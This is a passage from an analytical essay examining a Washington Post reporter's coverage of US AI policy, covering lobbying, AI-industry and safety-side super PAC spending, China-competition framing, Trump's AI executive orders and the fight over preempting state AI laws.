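These figures support the framing in Zakrzewski's stories, but they should be read with care. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on little else. Many of the clients, such as hospitals and retailers, mainly use AI and may want different rules from the companies that make it. Tanglis and O'Grady also conclude that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, which a count of lobbyists can't establish. Some of the growth may even result from the push for regulation, since clients also hire lobbyists because Congress is considering a subject.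 Public Citizen also takes a side in the debate. It had petitioned the Federal Election Commission for a rule on AI in campaign advertisements, as Zakrzewski noted in the ChatGPT story, where she called the group "left-leaning".

### Election money on both sides

Since 2025, AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC founded in August that year, began with more than $100 million. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Washington Post reported on the launch, but the copy in New Zealand media, *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025), credits only the newspaper. Without a confirmed byline, the story can't be attributed to Zakrzewski, although tech money in politics was central to her new White House beat.

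The group modeled itself on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that led a coalition spending more than $130 million on congressional races in 2024. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI regulation, thought the tactic could work even before the group bought any advertisements, as long as lawmakers knew it had the money to spend.

Safety advocates have money as well. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* compared what the two sides had left at the end of June 2026:

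| Super PAC | Position | Cash remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter regulation | $31.5 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | AI safety, backs Democrats | About $1.3 million |
| Public First PAC | AI safety, bipartisan | About $494,000 |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI safety and workers' rights | Nearly $400,000 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | AI safety, focuses on Republicans | Nearly $315,000 |

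Leading the Future had about twelve times as much money as the four safety groups combined, even after transferring $20 million to affiliates. But the table understates the safety side's funding. Public First Action, a non-profit tied to three of the committees, had received $20 million from Anthropic earlier in the year and passed nearly $10 million of that to Jobs and Democracy PAC. That committee spent heavily on Alex Bores, a New York candidate who supported AI safety rules and lost his primary.

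Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, is paying for the campaign for stronger rules, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million. It is therefore misleading to describe the contest as the industry against the public. A critic could suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that suit it, as critics suspected Smith in 2019.

The safety movement also had influence before it had super PACs. In the Post's 2025 story, Josh Vlasto, a leader of Leading the Future, said his opponents had spent a decade building a network of think tanks and policy organisations. The article added that many of them had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that now focuses largely on the dangers of advanced AI. Vlasto had an interest in making his opponents look formidable, but the network is still relevant to the question of who shapes AI policy.

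Zakrzewski's ChatGPT and whistleblower stories do not cover that funding, and the Daily Caller's account of her NIST investigation does not mention it. When she discussed influence on the podcast, she described the companies' lobbyists and treated civil society groups as the people warning about them. There was less reason to examine the safety side's election spending in 2023, before these super PACs existed, but the policy network was already in place. A reader of these stories would learn much more about who pays to weaken AI rules than about who pays to promote them.

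## Policy documents and spoken analysis: China and the states

In her September 2023 interview with Washington AI Network, Zakrzewski said competition with China might unite Democrats and Republicans on AI. She expected chief executives to raise it with lawmakers, some of whom already accepted that excessive regulation could harm the country's ability to compete. She described a "constant push and pull" in which Democrats in particular might want rules on safety or discrimination but would keep facing the question of whether their proposals would hold American companies back.

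Concern about China unites the parties less than it seems to. A senator who fears China may want fewer rules for American developers, more public money for research or tighter limits on selling chips abroad, and those policies help different people. When Haddad asked what the focus on China meant in practice, Zakrzewski described the argument over regulation and did not name a policy that both parties supported. She also described the argument as though safeguards and competitiveness conflict. Lawmakers were talking that way, but safeguards such as testing can also help a developer compete, because a hospital or an army has good reason to prefer a tested model.

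### China as a rival and as a regulator

Eight days later, the Post's report on the first AI Insight Forum used China differently. In the Press Herald copy, the reporters mention the country once, as an example of how far Congress was behind other governments. They write that China had issued rules for generative AI in July and that the European Union was close to a deal on its AI Act.

The podcast and the forum report therefore support opposite conclusions about regulation. A new rule seems to help China if China is a rival waiting for American companies to fall behind. But if China has already written its own rules, Congress looks slow, and there is less reason to fear losing to an unregulated competitor.

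Neither conclusion is reliable. The reporters added that the Chinese rules require AI to abide by the country's socialist ideology. A rule about what a chatbot may say about politics is not a safety test, and few Americans would want Congress to copy it. But complying with it presumably takes Chinese developers time and money, so anyone who bases an argument on the race with China has to compare the burdens in both countries. Zakrzewski didn't make that comparison on the podcast or, with her co-authors, in the forum report, though neither format left much room for it.

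The forum report also suggests a less competitive approach. Attendees described some consensus on international coordination, perhaps through an agency similar to nuclear regulators. A global agency would need China's cooperation. On the podcast, Zakrzewski discussed cooperation mainly with Britain, which she thought was balancing innovation and "responsible guardrails" much as the United States was. She described Britain's upcoming AI summit as an attempt to get countries to agree on the greatest threats, even if they regulated differently.

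### The draft order of July 2024

Zakrzewski had her best opportunity to write about the race with China in July 2024, when the Post saw a draft executive order on AI by allies of Donald Trump, then a candidate. They proposed a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". They also wanted "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and secure systems from foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI". Zakrzewski contrasted the plan with President Biden's 2023 order, which used emergency powers to require safety testing of the next generation of AI systems.

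The drafters chose the Manhattan Project comparison, which suggests a wartime race that the country must not lose. Senators at Altman's 2023 hearing had compared AI to the atomic bomb to stress its danger, but Trump's allies used the same history to argue for building faster.

Zakrzewski gave more attention to who would profit. She wrote in her first sentence, without attribution, that the draft signalled policies "favorable to Silicon Valley investors and companies". She later wrote that more military spending on AI would probably benefit Anduril, Palantir and Scale, technology companies that already had Pentagon contracts and whose executives had supported Trump. She then described endorsements from Elon Musk and the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, and a fundraiser at the home of the investor David Sacks. The last quotation comes from another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, who hoped Trump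 would build a cabinet of "extremely technical, thoughtful people".

China appears by name only twice in the story's 16 paragraphs, and neither mention concerns the draft. The first is about Project 2025, a separate plan by the conservative Heritage Foundation that included limits on China's access to AI. In the second, Trump recalls hearing from Silicon Valley "geniuses" that AI would need more energy if the country was to compete with China.

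This emphasis matches her investigations, in which she also followed money and influence. Since only the Post had the document, outsiders can't tell how much the drafters dwelt on China, and she may simply have been faithful to it. But the story tells readers who would gain from the plan and little about whether it was a good one. Nobody in it explains why the military needed AI so urgently or defends safety testing, and the complaint that Biden's order stifled innovation gets only a clause and a quotation from the Republican platform.

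When Zakrzewski asked about the draft, the Trump campaign sent her a link to a 2023 blog post, which said that no policy announcement was official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his campaign. Hilton Beckham, a spokeswoman for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank led by former Trump officials, said the document did not represent its "official position". She said the institute received thousands of policy ideas a month and that this was one of them. Her description suggests that the draft was unsolicited, but an anonymous source had told Zakrzewski that AFPI employees were involved in the effort. Both accounts could be true if staff members worked on it without the institute's endorsement.

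A later Post story makes the disclaimers look less important. *Trump allies urge focus on workers as White House boosts AI development*, which the Daily Herald ran without a byline, reported in November 2025 that half a dozen Cabinet secretaries had ties to AFPI and that the administration had quickly adopted the institute's policies on immigration, trade and taxation.

### Which ideas became policy

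Trump repealed Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed his own. O'Brien and Parvini (2025) reported that it would revoke past policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation".

The review of burdensome rules followed in July 2025, as part of the White House's AI Action Plan. According to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a guide for companies by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the White House told agencies to identify and dismantle unnecessary barriers to AI. It also called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case they relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". When the firm described the commission's record under Biden, it cited the ChatGPT inquiry that Zakrzewski had reported in 2023.

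The idea of "Manhattan Projects" returned in a milder form in November 2025, when the administration launched the Genesis Mission. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the administration as calling the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The 2024 draft was about military technology, but the mission uses federal computers and datasets to speed up research, and officials announced no new money for it. The Action Plan had already promised to accelerate the armed forces' adoption of AI.

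The industry-led evaluators have not appeared in the form the drafters proposed. The main federal testing centre, CAISSI, is still a division of the Commerce Department, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) noted in November.

Zakrzewski's attention to investors has held up well. Sacks became the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser while still working as an investor. Michael Kratsios, a former Scale executive, and Sriram Krishnan, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, helped develop the administration's AI plan and executive orders. Zakrzewski continued covering investors in *Elon Musk isn't the only tech leader*, written with her colleague Alemany, which described Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, "quietly and successfully" recruiting people for the new administration.

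Her story was a poorer guide to how the administration would justify its policies. The Action Plan's full title begins "Winning the Race", and Ford (2025) explained in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treated supremacy over China as fundamental to national security. Critics responded with a framing close to Zakrzewski's. In Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025), one technology advocate praised the plan as critical to outpacing China, while another dismissed it as a "Silicon Valley wishlist".

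### The early look at new models

In May 2026, Trump himself objected to a safeguard by citing competition with China. His advisers had prepared an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most powerful models to the government before release. He postponed it on the day he was due to sign it, while some of the executives he had invited were still travelling to Washington. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he did not want to get in the way of that (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*).

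Less than two weeks later, on 2 June, he signed a similar order. According to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, it was largely the same as an earlier draft the Post had obtained, but it gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as serving both innovation and security, and said it told agencies to prioritize defending military and civilian government computer systems. Worry about China had delayed the safeguard but not stopped it. It is less clear that the same worry shortened the preview.

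In the Post's report, *Trump signs order designed to give government early look*, Duncan and Zakrzewski (2026) wrote that advisers had been divided over how to respond to AI tools adept at breaking into computer systems. They attributed the May reversal to last-minute lobbying, while Trump had cited China. The two explanations are compatible, since lobbyists may well have made the argument he repeated. But as in 2024, the reporters' account draws attention to who was trying to influence the policy. Zakrzewski's byline shows that she was still covering the White House's AI policy for the Post four months after its February layoffs.

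### NetChoice and state technology laws

The framing of states acting before Washington is less well documented in Zakrzewski's work than the other four. The clearest example, from March 2023, is about social media. NetChoice, a trade group that the parent companies of Google and Facebook help fund, was opening a centre to coordinate lawsuits against technology laws. The available version of the story, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *NetChoice launches new litigation center*, has no byline, but NetChoice's launch statement directed readers to a Post story by Zakrzewski.

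She wrote, in her own voice, that the industry was scrambling to respond to a "patchwork of legislation" after "years of inaction in Congress". Companies complain of a patchwork to argue that state laws are a nuisance, while supporters of those laws cite congressional inaction to argue that they are necessary. By combining the two phrases, she made the patchwork look like a result of Congress's failure to act, which implies that a federal law would solve the problem.

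The rest of the story follows the industry's point of view. Zakrzewski called judges making decisions about technology companies the "newest regulatory threat", and she quoted only Chris Marchese, the centre's director, who said that online free speech and free enterprise were "under attack". No state official defends the laws in the Arkansas copy, though that copy may be missing some of the original text. She did report the group's funding, which NetChoice left out of its launch statement, and showed that both parties had passed laws the industry disliked. NetChoice was fighting laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate political content, and a California law on children's safety.

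LexisNexis reported that by September 2024 NetChoice had filed ten lawsuits against new state laws, mostly on social media and children's safety, and had won temporary injunctions in nine. NetChoice has since reported 25 active cases and a Supreme Court victory. The group applauded Trump when he moved against state AI laws in December 2025.

### California's bill, the moratorium and the December order

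Zakrzewski's confirmed stories do not cover the three biggest fights over state AI laws, but her byline may have been on other stories whose freely available copies no longer show it.

The first fight was over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

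In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Altman had told Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's leading advocate in the Senate, that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 different sets of rules. eWeek reported that Andreessen and Anduril founder Palmer Luckey had warned that state rules could give China an edge. But governors from both parties objected, according to the Associated Press' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025), and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The Markup (2025) reported that the Republicans who turned against the ban argued it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights.

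After Congress also declined to add a ban to a defence bill, Trump tried to curb state laws on his own. In an order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and the Commerce Department to list problematic laws. He also threatened to restrict some federal funding. He had already warned, PBS News reported, that "China will easily catch us" without one federal standard.

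The Post covered the conflict behind the order in a story based on interviews with more than a dozen people. According to The New Republic's summary, *MAGA and Silicon Valley Are Battling for Influence in the White House*, the story found that Trump's populist supporters and his technology advisers were competing for influence. The summary doesn't name the reporters, so the story can't be credited to Zakrzewski.

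### The arguments over preemption

The best argument for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, starts from the fact that developers offer the same model in every state. If 50 legislatures write different rules for it, a developer must either build 50 versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere, which lets one state set policy for the whole country. This burden is heaviest for small companies. If the rules also slow down research, China gains time without any effort of its own.

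The best case for state laws is that people are being harmed now and Congress has not acted. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who led the fight against the moratorium, said the December order threatened states for protecting residents from AI scams and deepfakes, and left consumers "without any protection" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order*, 2025). Republicans made a similar case in a Post story with no confirmed byline (Daily Herald, *The surprising issue driving a wedge between Trump and his MAGA base*). Utah Governor Spencer Cox said the country had already made the mistake of letting social media companies harm children. Angela Paxton, a state senator who had helped pass a Texas ban on sexually explicit AI content featuring children, said preemption would obliterate such work.

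Trump and Cantwell both say they want a national standard. They disagree about what it should contain and whether states should have to stop regulating AI before it exists. The patchwork argument is much stronger for replacing state laws with a federal one than for suspending them without a replacement, as the moratorium would have done.

The burden also depends on which laws people mean. The Daily Herald's examples include protections for whistleblowers at AI companies in California, a Texas ban on governments using AI to decide who gets welfare benefits, and an Ohio provision against marrying an AI system. The Texas and Ohio measures would hardly slow a developer training a new model. SB 53 applies directly to such developers, so the China argument has to be about laws like it. Its supporters still need to show that publishing a safety plan takes long enough to affect the race.

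### State laws since the order

Lawyers doubted from the start that the December order would stop states from regulating AI. Legal experts told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) that the order relied on a flimsy interpretation of the Constitution. LAist quoted Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, saying that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action". In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

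In March 2026, Washington state lawmakers passed a bill on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. The conservative site Townhall presented this as defiance of the president in *Washington Passes Sweeping AI 'Companion Chatbot' Bill* (2026). By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning, according to FeedBagel's summary of an Associated Press story, *States advance AI regulations despite Trump's warning against state-level action*. They were focusing on how children and employers use AI and on requiring developers to prevent catastrophes. Lawmakers had backed away from broader bills after governors vetoed or derailed them as too onerous.

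Both sides can find support in these laws. More states are writing rules on more subjects, as people who complain of a patchwork predicted. But the governors' vetoes show that states also worry about burdening the industry, and the narrower laws mostly address specific harms. The evidence on China is thin. When Trump postponed his own order in May 2026, he said the United States was leading China, and by then states had been passing AI laws for years. The lead might have been larger without those laws, but his claim is hard to reconcile with his warning six months earlier that China would "easily" catch up.

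The dispute returned to Congress in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework and override state laws. According to WLF (2026), a legal foundation's blog, preemption would need a compromise between the parties even with all three branches of government involved.
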